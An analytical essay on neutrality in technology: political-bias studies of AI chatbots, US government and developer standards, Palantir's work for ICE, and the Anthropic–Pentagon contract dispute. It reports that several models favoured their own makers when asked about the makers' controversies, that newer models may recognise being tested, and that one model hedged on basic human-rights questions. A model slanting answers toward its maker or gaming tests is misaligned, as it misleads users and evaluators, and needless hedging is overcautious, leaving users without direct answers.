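A company, too, can be neutral in one sense and not in another. Imagine a messaging company that answers every valid government request for data and rejects every invalid one, whoever the request concerns. One year the government is pursuing people who have overstayed their visas, and 900 of its 1,000 requests concern immigrants. After an election, a new government turns to armed militias, and 900 requests concern their members. The company treats everyone alike in both years, but the burden falls mostly on whichever group the government is pursuing. (Palantir's work for administrations of both parties raises the same issue.) If the managers adopted the rule to please the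 first government, the company isn't neutral in aim either, though nobody could tell from how it handles the requests.

Neutrality of effect would be a strange goal for a company answering requests for data. To affect every group equally, it would have to hand over data on people nobody suspected, or defy valid warrants once it had disclosed its quota of data on one group. Neutral treatment is probably the most anyone can ask of a company when a request arrives. But governments decide which requests are valid, and a rule for answering them doesn't cover how much data the company should keep.

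### The word "platform"

The communication scholar Tarleton Gillespie argued in *The Politics of "Platforms"* (2010) that companies such as YouTube claim neutrality simply by calling themselves platforms. In computing, a platform is something on which other people can build software. The word's older senses include a raised surface to stand on, a basis for opportunity and the place from which a candidate speaks. All of these senses suggest something level and open to anyone. Gillespie thought the word's vagueness helped companies promise users a place to speak and advertisers an audience, while telling lawmakers that they merely carried other people's words and shouldn't be liable for them.

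Gillespie's evidence covers what companies say, so it shows that they claim neutrality but not that the claim is false. Testing the claim requires looking at what they do. *Islands of Algorithmic Integrity*, an essay in the Southern California Law Review, lists some of the measures companies have designed their feeds to maximise. Facebook at one time chose "meaningful social interactions", YouTube chose watch time, and TikTok chose a mixture of likes, comments and watching. The essay calls such choices unavoidably normative. A company that makes one isn't just providing a level surface, though it could still be neutral in a narrower sense, for example by ranking both parties' posts with the same formula.

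Some laws require this kind of narrow neutrality. Finke and Casper mention the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which forbids the largest platforms from ranking their own services above similar ones from other companies. They also mention the fairness doctrine, which required American broadcasters to give contrasting views on political issues a chance to be heard. Such rules specify who the sides are and what the company owes them, so people can check compliance.

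### Is neutrality possible for an AI model?

A chatbot has to choose its words, so it can't just pass on what others have written. Fisher and colleagues define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argue that no model can achieve it. One reason is that being neutral means endorsing values such as tolerance and civility, which some people reject. Another is that a moderate view is also a political position, so there is no neutral point between left and right. Saying nothing also tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. Finally, nobody could confirm that a model was neutral, because its effects are uncertain and its developers' intentions are hidden.

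They add technical reasons. Models learn from text that people wrote and from people's ratings of answers, and both may be biased. The models' answers also vary at random, so a model that is neutral on average can still give a particular user a slanted answer.

How much this proves depends on which sense of neutrality is meant. A football referee is committed to fair play but can still apply the rules equally to both teams, so the point about tolerance shows only that nobody is neutral about everything. The argument about inaction is strong against neutrality of effect but weak against neutrality of aim. Neutrality of aim is hard to verify because intentions can be hidden, but that doesn't make it impossible, and sometimes there is written evidence of what was intended. Finke and Casper recall that xAI's head of engineering, Igor Babuschkin, acknowledged that Grok's standing instructions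 had been changed to tell it to disregard sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Neutrality of treatment is the easiest to test, because a researcher can swap the sides in a question and compare the answers.

Fisher and colleagues don't conclude that developers should give up. They quote Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and propose eight ways to approximate it:

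| Approximation | What the developer does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Has the model decline the question | Users may miss information they need, such as what their rights are |
| Avoidance | Has it give related facts without answering | The choice of facts can suggest an answer |
| Reasonable pluralism | Has it present all reasonable views | Someone must decide which views are reasonable |
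| Output transparency | Labels a slanted answer as slanted | The answer may persuade people anyway |
| Uniform neutrality | Gives similar answers whoever asks, and on similar topics | The model can't adapt to what a user wants |
| Reflective neutrality | Matches the model to each user's own leaning | Users hear fewer opposing views |
| System transparency | Publishes the model's overall biases | Publishing a bias doesn't remove it |
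| Neutrality through diversity | Leaves users to choose among many differently biased systems | Contradictory answers can confuse people, and some systems may spread falsehoods |

These methods conflict. A developer can't give everyone the same answer and also match each user's politics. Companies "approximating neutrality" may therefore be working toward different goals, rather than toward the same goal at different speeds, and a company that uses the phrase should say which method it means.

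Neutrality can also be a mistake, as it would be if a chatbot offered two sides on whether people should be free from slavery. Fisher and colleagues tested several models on questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which they wanted the models to answer directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, instead presented several perspectives in 68.8% of cases. The researchers chose the desired answers themselves, and another model did the labelling, so the exact figure matters less than the pattern.

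### Neutrality as balanced approval

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, define neutrality by how people on each side react. They ask people how far they agree that they approve of an answer, and convert the replies into scores from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 1 for "strongly agree". Averaging these gives one score for each side, *s*₁ and *s*₂. The definition has two parts:

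1. The answer must lie on the *Pareto frontier*, which means that no other answer would raise one side's score without lowering the other's.
2. Among the answers on the frontier, the neutral one has the smallest gap between the two scores, |*s*₁ − *s*₂|.

Suppose that a user asks whether the state should pay for school vouchers, and that supporters and opponents of vouchers rate five possible answers. The scores are invented:

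| Answer | Supporters | Opponents | Gap | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to discuss vouchers | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | No |
| Argues for vouchers | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.31 | Yes |
| Argues against vouchers | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.28 | Yes |
| Gives an overview that leans against | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 | Yes |
| Presents the case for each side | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.02 | Yes |

The refusal has no gap, but it is not on the frontier because both sides prefer the answer that presents each case. Of the remaining four answers, that one has the smallest gap, so it is the neutral one.

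To see whether such answers exist in practice, Stray and colleagues chose 20 contested American issues, including abortion, gun control and immigration, and took ten questions about each from Reddit posts. They collected eight answers to each question, five of which were the ordinary answers of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama models. GPT also wrote one answer for each side and a balanced answer, which gave each side a short paragraph and ended with a sentence about trade-offs. The 7,434 American participants each gave their position on four issues and rated one answer on each issue, without knowing which model had written it.

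Every issue had an answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides. The balanced answers did best, averaging 0.68 with the more conservative side of an issue and 0.69 with the more liberal side. They met the definition of neutrality on 60% of issues, while no other type met it on more than 15%. The ordinary answers from GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama all scored higher with the more liberal side, and GPT had the widest gap, 0.72 to 0.60. Grok's scores were almost even at 0.61 and 0.60, but its answers were on the frontier for only one issue in twenty, because another answer nearly always scored higher with one side without scoring lower with the other.

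On average, a balanced answer scored less than 10% below one that took the reader's own side. The gap was much larger on some issues, reaching 26% for conservatives on abortion. One participant rejected the idea of balance on school vouchers, writing that "There are not two sides of this coin".

This is good evidence that people who disagree about a policy can agree that an answer is acceptable. But an acceptable answer may not be neutral. Equal approval shows how satisfied readers are, but not whose opinions the answer changes or who gains power as a result. People can also approve of something false. Stray and colleagues chose questions about values to limit this problem. They also expect each side to punish misleading arguments from the other, but they haven't tested that.

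Under this definition, a side also benefits from being harder to please. Suppose that supporters of vouchers in the example above became more suspicious of AI and marked every answer 0.2 lower. The frontier would stay the same, but the balanced answer would have a gap of 0.18 and the answer arguing *for* vouchers a gap of 0.11, so the one-sided answer would count as the neutral one. The balanced answers' nearly equal scores suggest that this wasn't a serious problem in the study. It could become one if companies trained their models on such ratings, because campaigners would have a reason to complain about every answer.

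### When the maker is a side

People usually test models on disputes between left and right, but the company that makes a model also has its own interests. Finke and Casper investigated whether models play down their makers' controversies. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and used 25 prompt templates to ask 21 of those companies' models about the stories. Other models then graded how favourable each answer was.

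Finke and Casper adjusted for differences between stories and between models, because one company's scandals may be milder than another's and some models are more favourable to every company. They then checked whether models were more favourable to their own makers than those differences would explain. On their scale, 0 means no favouritism, and 1 means that a model is entirely favourable to its maker and entirely unfavourable to every other company.

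xAI's models scored 0.148, DeepSeek's 0.082, Anthropic's 0.047 and OpenAI's 0.036. All four results are very unlikely to be due to chance. The models from Alibaba, Meta and Google showed no significant favouritism. In one of the more extreme answers, Grok 4.3 considered a post about Grok consulting Musk's posts before answering a question on Israel and Gaza. Asked whether the user should change how they dealt with xAI, it replied, "No changes needed."

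These models were not neutral in treatment, but the study can't determine whether their makers intended the favouritism. A company might train a model to protect its reputation, or it might cause the same behaviour by accident, for instance by training on text its employees wrote. The behaviour might also have emerged by itself. Anthropic instructs Claude not to privilege the company's interests, but also to be careful about harming its reputation. For all four companies, the newest model tested was the least partial. That may be real progress, but newer models may also be better at recognising a test.

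Anyone who reads a single answer from one of these models would probably not notice any favouritism. It appears only across many answers, so a company's promise of neutrality means little unless an outsider checks it.

### What governments and developers ask for

In July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an order that requires the language models federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's answers, unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them. Because this rule concerns what developers intend, the liberal lean that Stray and colleagues measured would not in itself break it, since a lean can arise unintentionally.

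The order's aim is not obviously neutral. The only dogma it names is "diversity, equity, and inclusion", in which it includes concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, and it names nothing from the right. According to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025), Trump said the day he signed it that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* questions what being free of such dogmas could mean in practice. Still, one of the order's complaints would be fair whoever made it. It describes a model that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races, which is plainly not neutral.

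The rules for carrying out the order are more even-handed. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office, repeats the ban on favouring ideological dogmas but drops the words "such as DEI". Agencies must obtain basic documents from suppliers, such as summaries of how a model was trained. They may also ask for the model's standing instructions and the results of bias tests, such as tests using pairs of prompts on political topics. Officials can't see a developer's intentions, but they can read the instructions and compare the answers, so in practice a rule about the developer's aim becomes partly a test of how the model treats different political views. National security systems are exempt, though the memorandum encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. The Department of Energy (2026)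 set out the two principles in a May letter on its own purchasing.

The developers' own standards also mix the senses of neutrality. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, forbids them to steer users "in pursuit of an agenda", which is a rule about aim. On disputed topics, models should give each view attention in proportion to how widely people accept it and how strong the evidence is. This applies one rule to every view but can give some views more space than others. The neutrality has limits, since a model should clearly state that slavery and genocide are wrong. It is also only a default, so a business that builds on OpenAI's models can have them argue one side.

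OpenAI tests whether a model treats questions equally regardless of their political slant. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with each topic phrased in five ways from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. The quality of the reasoning should not depend on the phrasing. OpenAI found little bias on neutral or mildly slanted questions and a moderate amount on emotionally charged ones. Charged liberal questions influenced the answers most.

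Anthropic's standard is also mainly about treatment. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), the company says it wants opposing views to receive "equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis". It gave models 1,350 pairs of requests from opposite political positions, such as two persuasive essays, and had a Claude model grade whether the answers were equally helpful. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 scored 96%, two Claude models scored 95% and 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89%, and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. Anthropic used its own model to grade its competitors, which is a reason for suspicion, but GPT-5 agreed with the Claude grader 92% of the time, and Anthropic published the test for others to run.

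A newer Claude model still scored higher with liberals than with conservatives in the study by Stray and colleagues, 0.70 to 0.64. The results are compatible because a model can write equally good essays for both sides on request and still choose facts and words that one side prefers when someone asks an open question. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character the company wants Claude to have, covers both by saying that Claude should be even-handed and that people across the political spectrum should rightly see it as fair. Businesses that use Claude can turn this balance off, for instance for debate practice. Anthropic also concedes that its approach to ethics is "not fully neutral" between philosophical positions.

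A developer that adopts any of these standards is not promising neutrality of effect, in the sense of leaving each side equally powerful. Omitting that promise is sensible because no developer could keep it, but users who hear the word "neutral" may well assume the developer has made it.

### Does neutrality favour the status quo?

Many critics object that treating unequal sides equally preserves the stronger side's advantage. Stray and colleagues cite the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon's argument that formal equality reproduces existing oppression. OpenAI accepts a version of this objection. Its rules for models describe refusing to discuss a polarising topic as an implicit endorsement of the status quo. But its rule about proportionate attention can also favour the status quo. A chatbot in 1850 that gave views space according to their public acceptance would have given very little to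 the case for votes for women. Considering evidence as well would have helped only partly, because the dispute was largely about values.

Stray and colleagues give three replies. First, their method gives both sides' approval equal weight, whatever each side's size, so a minority gets more weight than it would if each person counted equally. Second, a model that openly favoured the weaker side would lose the other side's trust, and people would retreat to separate sources of information. Third, opponents often disagree about which side is weaker.

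The reply about minorities works for a group large enough to count as a side. Stray and colleagues suggest choosing the sides by how many people hold a position, so a very small group might not be included. Prisoners and undocumented immigrants, who have most to fear from some surveillance tools, could easily be left out. The point about trust is plausible, but their study measured approval of single answers, not the effects on a society that shares a chatbot. Disagreement about who is weaker is a good reason for a company to be cautious about correcting an imbalance, but it doesn't show that the sides are equal.

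The objection is stronger against a company that holds data than against a chatbot. A chatbot that presents the case against a police database gives the database's opponents arguments they can use. But a company that answers every valid request for data under one rule, however scrupulously, leaves the government's power over those opponents unchanged. To reduce that power, the company would have to collect less data or delete it sooner, and neutrality between the people in its files gives it no particular reason to do either.

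Neutrality is still a useful guide. No judge is perfectly impartial, but we still object to one who takes bribes. Researchers have measured differences between models that are large enough to matter, and a developer whose model scores 66% for even-handedness can't excuse that by pointing out that no model scores 100%. Neutrality is a clear guide when people agree on who the sides are and what equal treatment would be. For example, xAI could train Grok to discuss Musk's controversies the same way it discusses those of other companies' executives, without first deciding what a neutral answer about abortion would be.

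## Whether a supplier answers for what its customers do

A company can treat all its customers alike and still share the blame for what one of them does. Palantir has sold data software to American administrations of both parties for about two decades. In early 2026 it argued publicly with EFF, the digital-rights group, about how responsible it is for what ICE does with that software. Palantir explained its reasons at unusual length, while a court case in Oregon was producing sworn evidence about one of the tools.

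### The defence and its missing premise

The supplier's defence runs as follows:

1. The customer owns the data.
2. The customer decides how to use the software.
3. The use is lawful.
4. A company that supplies a tool for lawful use does not answer for what the customer does with it.
5. So the supplier is not responsible.

Palantir makes the first two points in its privacy statement, where it calls itself a "data processor" that follows its customers' instructions. In July 2025 it told Amnesty International that it was "not an oversight authority entrusted with scrutinizing or questioning executive branch actors", as quoted in The Washington Post's *How Palantir shifted course to play key role in ICE deportations*.

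The fourth premise usually goes unstated, and as a general rule it is false. A firm that printed the passbooks black South Africans had to carry under apartheid could point out that the government owned the records, decided whom to stop and acted within its own laws, but few people now would say that the firm bore no responsibility. Anyone who relies on this defence therefore has to explain why their case is different, perhaps by arguing that the customer is a democracy whose courts can stop abuses, or that the supplier couldn't have known what would happen.

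Customer and supplier can both be responsible for the same wrong. People who make the defence also tend to treat responsibility as a fixed amount to be split between them, but a bank robber is no less guilty because someone else drove the getaway car. Similarly, ICE can be fully responsible for an unlawful arrest, and a company that helped can still be responsible for its part.

### Palantir's case

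EFF published a critical report on Palantir's immigration work in January 2026, then sent the company written questions. Palantir (2026) answered on 6 March in a letter from Courtney Bowman, its director of privacy and civil liberties engineering.

Critics often accuse Palantir of building a master database that combines federal departments' records. Bowman denies this and says no customer has asked for a master list to watch citizens. He says each customer's copy of the software is "legally, technically, and operationally distinct", and that when Palantir helps departments share data, it does so under the Privacy Act of 1974 and other rules. He also denies any part in a database of protesters. Customs and Border Protection, which critics often group with ICE, is not a customer, and EFF now accepts this.

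Palantir works on ELITE, an ICE tool for finding people to deport. According to Bowman, ELITE is meant to find the likely addresses of particular people, such as those with final removal orders or serious criminal charges. The data Palantir combines can also protect people, because it lets an officer see that a court has suspended someone's removal or that their immigration status rules it out.

Palantir's software keeps a permanent log of everything users do, which investigators can use to look into misuse. Alex Karp, the company's chief executive, has argued that ICE's critics should want the agency to use more of it, because it helps hold officials to the rules. That is plausible if the alternative is an agency passing around spreadsheits that nobody tracks. But ICE bought the software to speed up deportations, so more of it could mean both better records and more arrests.

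Bowman argues mainly for engagement. Security and privacy are both human rights that sometimes conflict, and Palantir thinks it can protect both by working with the agencies that have to reconcile them. The company says it regularly turns down work that doesn't fit its values, but that the answer to a hard problem "is not to flee". It has worked with ICE since the first Obama administration, and negotiations for the recent pilot contract began under President Biden. Bowman contrasts this lasting support for institutions with "pledging support conditioned on political orientation".

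This is neutrality of treatment, but Palantir hasn't always applied it. In 2020, during the first Trump administration, it told Amnesty that it had declined contracts with ICE's deportation branch "under the current Administration" because it feared serious human rights violations. A defender could rightly reply that refusing an agency because of its conduct is different from refusing it because of the president's party. But that distinction also means that serving both parties doesn't answer a complaint about conduct.

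According to Palantir's code of conduct, which Bowman quotes, technology is "not ethically neutral, and can be used for good or harm". Someone who holds the value-neutrality thesis could accept the second half of that sentence, but Palantir treats it as a reason to build in safeguards. The company therefore agrees with EFF that it has some responsibility, though they disagree about how much and what would be enough to meet it.

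### EFF's case and the evidence for it

EFF argues that Palantir should end its contract with ICE. It judges the company by results, writing that "human rights are an outcome, not just a process." In its view, a framework for assessing risk is worth little unless reports of abuse lead the company to change the product, cut off access or end the contract. EFF asked Palantir what reports of misuse it had received and what it had done about them. Palantir gave no examples and cited the confidentiality of its contracts.

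Much of the dispute is about ELITE, short for Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*, a January 2026 article, describes the tool from a leaked user guide. An officer sees a map of people ICE might detain, can filter it by criteria such as criminal history, and can then select people one at a time or draw a shape to see those inside it. Each person has a dossier with a photo, date of birth and address, plus a score out of 100 for confidence in the address, based on its source and how recent it is. The guide also includes an instruction to confirm that each target is removable before acting.

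The sworn evidence comes from a raid in Woodburn, Oregon, in October 2025. ICE officers broke a van's window, pulled out a 45-year-old woman and, according to her lawyers, arrested more than 30 other people that day. In December a deportation officer, whom court records call JB, testified that ELITE shows how many people are living in an area and how likely they are to be there. JB said officers would go to a denser area and skip a house with one pin and a 10% likelihood that the person was there.

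In February 2026 the judge in the case, Mustafa Kasubhai, wrote that officers had been "casting dragnets" over towns where they believed farm workers lived. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* reports that, according to testimony his opinion drew on, ELITE's map plotted people with an "immigration nexus" and its leads were generally "not accurate". A nexus could mean little more than earlier contact with the immigration authorities, and the people plotted could include some who had since become citizens.

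The evidence about Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, is weaker than EFF suggests. EFF attributes the use of Medicaid data to the sworn testimony, but in the passages that 404 Media published, JB said only that the app "pulls from all kinds of sources". The leaked guide does list the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees Medicaid, as a source of addresses. *Palantir/ICE connections draw fire as questions raised about tool tracking Medicaid data* (Bove, 2026) also reports an agreement that would let ICE receive the personal data of nearly 80 million Medicaid patients. Medicaid addresses therefore probably reach ELITE, but this is an inference.

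| Claim | Basis | Palantir's answer |
|---|---|---|
| ELITE estimates where particular people live | Sworn testimony and leaked guide | Agrees |
| Officers use it to choose areas where many targets live | Sworn testimony | Denies that this is its purpose |
| Addresses come from the health department | Leaked guide | Says there "may be" limited sharing with ICE |
| Some of those addresses are from Medicaid | Inference from the guide and the agreement | Neither confirms nor denies it |
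| Officers can turn off filters to see every target in a "special operation" | Leaked guide, as EFF quotes it | Doesn't address it |
| ICE keeps a database of protesters | An officer's remark to people at a protest | Denies involvement and knows of no such database |

Palantir's description of ELITE and JB's testimony can both be true. The company may have meant the tool for finding named people, and officers may have used it to find neighbourhoods with many targets. But a map that shows where targets cluster makes that easy, so Palantir can hardly have been surprised.

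EFF calls the denial of a master database a red herring, because it never alleged one. It objects that ICE can search several databases from one screen, and the distinction may make little practical difference to an officer. Keeping the databases separate has some value, since a department can stop sharing its records more easily than it can retrieve them from a common store. But separation does little to protect a patient whose address has already gone from a health department's files to an ICE officer's map.

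EFF's test of outcomes is also weak, because a supplier doesn't control most of them. EFF cites figures showing that nearly one in five ICE arrests were street arrests of Latino people with no criminal history or removal order, but it doesn't show how many of those arrests involved ELITE. It also asks Palantir to account for its tools in connection with the deaths of Renée Good and Alex Pretti. An ICE officer shot Good, but a Border Patrol officer killed Pretti, and Palantir doesn't supply the agency that the Border Patrol belongs to. A fairer test would cover the outcomes that Palantir could have changed.

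### How the defence holds up

ICE and other agencies own the data, but people object to Palantir's role in combining it. Palantir describes its role in ELITE as "data integration", which means making records from different places usable together. An address in a health department's files poses little danger to a patient until it appears on an officer's map, and Palantir is paid to help put it there.

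ICE decides whom to arrest, but someone designed the map, and Palantir's involvement didn't end with a sale, as a hardware shop's does when it sells a hammer. 404 Media found a $29.9 million contract addendum, starting in September 2025, for Palantir to "continue configuration and engineering services" for ELITE and other tools for at least a year. A company that is still working on a tool can respond to what it learns about how the tool is used.

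Whether the use is lawful is partly for the courts to decide. In February 2026 a judge barred ICE from making civil immigration arrests in Oregon without a warrant unless the officer first has good reason to think that the particular person would escape before the officer could get one, according to the summary in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*. The government appealed. On 2 November the judge found that the defendants had "consistently failed to follow" the order, according to the docket in Habeas Dockets' *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*.

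Palantir isn't a defendant in the case, and the judge's order concerns how officers made arrests, not whether they could look at a map. The company can fairly say that no court has found its own conduct unlawful, but its defence also requires that its customer's operations have all been lawful, which it can't claim. Palantir also tells EFF that its legal responsibilities are only "the floor" for assessing risk, so by its own standard, showing that a use is lawful isn't a complete defence.

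### Causing, contributing and being linked

Palantir has endorsed the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a set of standards from 2011. Amnesty International's *Palantir* (2025), the letter that drew the company's remark about oversight, explains that they apply over and above national law. The principles separate three ways in which a company can be involved in harm:

| Involvement | Example | What the company should do |
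|---|---|---|
| Causing | A factory poisons its own workers | Stop, and help to put the harm right |
| Contributing | An internet company gives a government data about users, and the government prosecutes dissidents with it | Stop its own part, press the others to stop, and help to put the harm right |
| Directly linked | A clothing brand's supplier breaks its contract by passing embroidery to child workers | Use its influence to prevent or reduce the harm, and consider leaving if that fails |

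The examples of contributing and being linked come from the UN human rights office's 2012 guide to the principles. A company that is only linked to a harm has no duty under the principles to compensate anyone. John Ruggie, who drafted the principles, later explained that the line between contributing and being linked is a matter of degree. It depends on how far the company enabled or encouraged the harm, whether it knew or should have known about it, and how good its efforts to prevent it were.

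ICE officers made the Woodburn arrests, so Palantir didn't cause them. But if the arrests were as the judge described, the company was at least directly linked to them, since JB indicated that officers had used ELITE to generate leads for the raid. It is harder to say whether Palantir contributed to the arrests, because ELITE was one tool among several and the officers stopped the woman's van after checking its number plate in another database.

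Under Ruggie's factors, Palantir's position has worsened. In October 2025 it might not have known how officers in Oregon used the map. By 6 March 2026 it had a leaked guide, an officer's testimony and a judge's opinion to consider, and it was answering questions about them. If it has not since changed the features that help officers choose areas, it is probably now contributing to any similar arrests. If it has restricted those features, it may be only linked to such arrests. The company hasn't told the public whether it has restricted them.

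Amnesty concluded earlier that Palantir was "risking contributing" to serious violations and should stop its immigration work. Amnesty suspected that the State Department used Palantir's software for "Catch and Revoke", a programme that monitors foreign students' social media, because the software had matching capabilities. This part of its argument was weak, since matching capabilities show only that the software could do the job. Palantir's 2020 letter gave Amnesty a better argument, because it proves that the company recognised the danger in deportation work five years before taking on that work.

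An outside reviewer could check what Palantir has done since. In February 2026, New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, asked the company's board to commission such a review (*Letter to Palantir Technologies Requesting Third-Party Human Rights Risk Assessment*). The immigrant-rights group Just Futures Law has also sued ICE for records about its use of Palantir's tools (404 Media, *Immigrant Rights Lawyers File Lawsuit Over Palantir’s ELITE*).

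### If someone else would build it

Suppliers often say that if they refused a contract, a less careful company would take it. The philosopher Bernard Williams examined this reasoning in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973) through an invented chemist, George, who has a family to support and can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague points out that the research will go on anyway, and that the man who will otherwise get the job would pursue the research with more zeal.

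A utilitarian, who judges actions by their consequences, should tell George to accept, because his family would gain and the weapons would be developed more slowly. Williams disagreed. He argued that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, and that it is unreasonable to expect George to drop his deepest convictions whenever other people's plans make that the efficient thing to do. But he accepted that integrity can be outweighed. In a companion example, a traveller, Jim, can save nineteen villagers from execution by shooting a twentieth, and Williams thought Jim should probably do it.

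Palantir's situation differs from George's in three ways. First, George knows who would replace him. When ICE gave Palantir a $30 million contract without competitive bidding in April 2025, it said Palantir was "the only source" that could do the work without unacceptable delays. ICE had a reason to exaggerate, because it needed to justify skipping the competition. But if its statement was even roughly true, a refusal would have slowed the project.

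George would also do some good in the laboratory by working slowly, whereas Palantir promised speed. ICE wanted the system to minimise the "time and resource expenditure" of deportations, and a contractor can't deliver that while deliberately working slowly. So Palantir can be better than its replacement only if its safeguards are better, and do enough good to outweigh any extra speed.

Finally, George needs the money more than Palantir did. The contract had grown to about $60 million by September 2025, according to The Washington Post. That is roughly 2% of Palantir's 2024 revenue. Palantir might have lost other federal work by refusing, but it would hardly have gone out of business.

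It is less clear that a company can have integrity in Williams's sense, since it has no convictions apart from those of the people who run it. But it can make public commitments that others may rely on. "Another company would build the tool anyway" is a poor excuse for breaking one, because every supplier in a competitive market could say the same. If five companies could each build the tool, each could point to the other four, and nobody would be responsible for building it.

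### Staying or leaving

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin treat complicity as knowingly contributing to someone else's wrongdoing. A person can be complicit without sharing the wrongdoer's aims, though sharing them makes the complicity worse. The blame also depends on how bad the wrong is, how much the contribution matters to it, and how freely and knowingly the person acted. On their view, complicity always counts against an action, but stronger reasons can outweigh it.

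Their examples include the aid agencies that worked in camps for Rwandan refugees in 1994. Some organisers of the genocide controlled the camps and used the aid to rebuild their power. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières left, while other sections stayed for a time to treat the refugees. Staying made them complicit to some extent, but it may still have been right because patients would have died without them.

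The case for staying therefore depends on what staying achieves. The aid workers could show this by counting their patients. Palantir could show it by naming a feature it had removed or a user it had cut off, as Flock did when it took federal agencies out of its wider searches. Karp told Wired in 2025 that he had "pulled things" that broke the company's code of conduct and would do so again, but The Washington Post's account of the interview doesn't identify any of them. Palantir may well have influenced ICE in private, but without an example, an outsider can't distinguish successful engagement from ordinary business.

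Audit logs don't fill this gap. They could help ICE catch an officer who looks up an ex-girlfriend, but they are much less likely to stop a sweep ordered by the officer's superiors, who would see nothing in the log to punish. EFF adds that authoritarian governments have often kept thorough records of their own abuses. The logs would protect people better if a court or an independent inspector regularly read them.

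Leaving has costs too. ICE would still have its data and might move to software with fewer controls, and Palantir would lose whatever influence it has. But much of a supplier's influence comes from the customer's belief that it might leave. By promising institutions its "enduring support", Palantir makes that threat less credible. Persuasion alone also seems unlikely to work on an agency that, according to a federal judge, has repeatedly failed to follow a court order. Changing the software doesn't depend on persuasion, although ICE could cancel the contract in response. (Whether a company should be able to impose such limits on an elected government is a separate question, which also arises over use restrictions in AI contracts.)

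Employees face the same choice on a smaller scale. In May 2025 thirteen former Palantir employees published a letter accusing large technology companies, including Palantir, of being "increasingly complicit" in normalising authoritarianism. NPR's *Former Palantir workers condemn company's work with Trump administration* reports that the group included engineers, managers and a former member of the privacy and civil liberties team. They wrote that Palantir was violating the principles that had attracted them to it, and urged other technology workers to resist.

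The letter shows that thirteen people who knew Palantir's safeguards from the inside no longer trusted its leaders to apply them. It isn't evidence of how ICE used ELITE, because they wrote it before anyone had testified about the system. Thirteen is a small fraction of a company of about 4,000, but the others' silence is hard to interpret, because Palantir asks most departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements and many still own its shares.

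Brianna Katherine Martin, a Palantir strategist, resigned that month over the company's expanded work with ICE. The Washington Post reported that some employees who stayed were discussing whether Palantir should drop the contract if ICE's use of the software became extrajudicial or violated the company's civil liberties principles. In November 2026, a judge made a finding about the Oregon arrests that they could use in that discussion.

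## Whether companies or governments should set the limits on surveillance

If a supplier shares responsibility for what its customers do, it seems to need some freedom to refuse them. But a company that refuses a government, or sells to it only on conditions, restricts officials who answer to voters. There are three main views about who should set the limits. One is that an elected government should decide how to use the tools it buys, within the law. Another is that a company may refuse uses it thinks wrong. The third is that legislatures should settle the matter for every agency and supplier at once, instead of leaving it to either party.

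All three came up in 2026, when the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over a contract and two federal courts ruled on the result.

### The dispute over "any lawful use"

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its terms for the public, allowing analysis of foreign intelligence, for example, but they still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin set out this history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

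In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and let the department use Claude for all lawful purposes. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, made this demand general policy in a memorandum on AI strategy, which instructed officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services. The memorandum also called for models "free from usage policy constraints", according to *When the Court Said Orwellian*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum.

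Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. It argued that AI had changed what surveillance could do "in ways that existing law was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Anthropic has expertise in how Claude behaves that the Pentagon lacks, but its view that the law is out of date is one among many. The company also appealed to conscience, saying that dropping the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

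On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him three days to accept. Hegseth said that otherwise he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin pointed out that these threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats Claude as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential.

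Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes.

### The case for leaving it to an elected government

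Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", and said that such decisions did not belong to "unelected tech executives". Behind the insults is a serious argument:

1. Decisions about whom the state may watch affect everyone.
2. So the people who make them should be people whom voters can remove.
3. Voters can't remove a company's executives.
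4. A supplier that forbids a lawful use takes part of the decision away from officials.
5. So a supplier should either sell for every lawful use or not sell at all.

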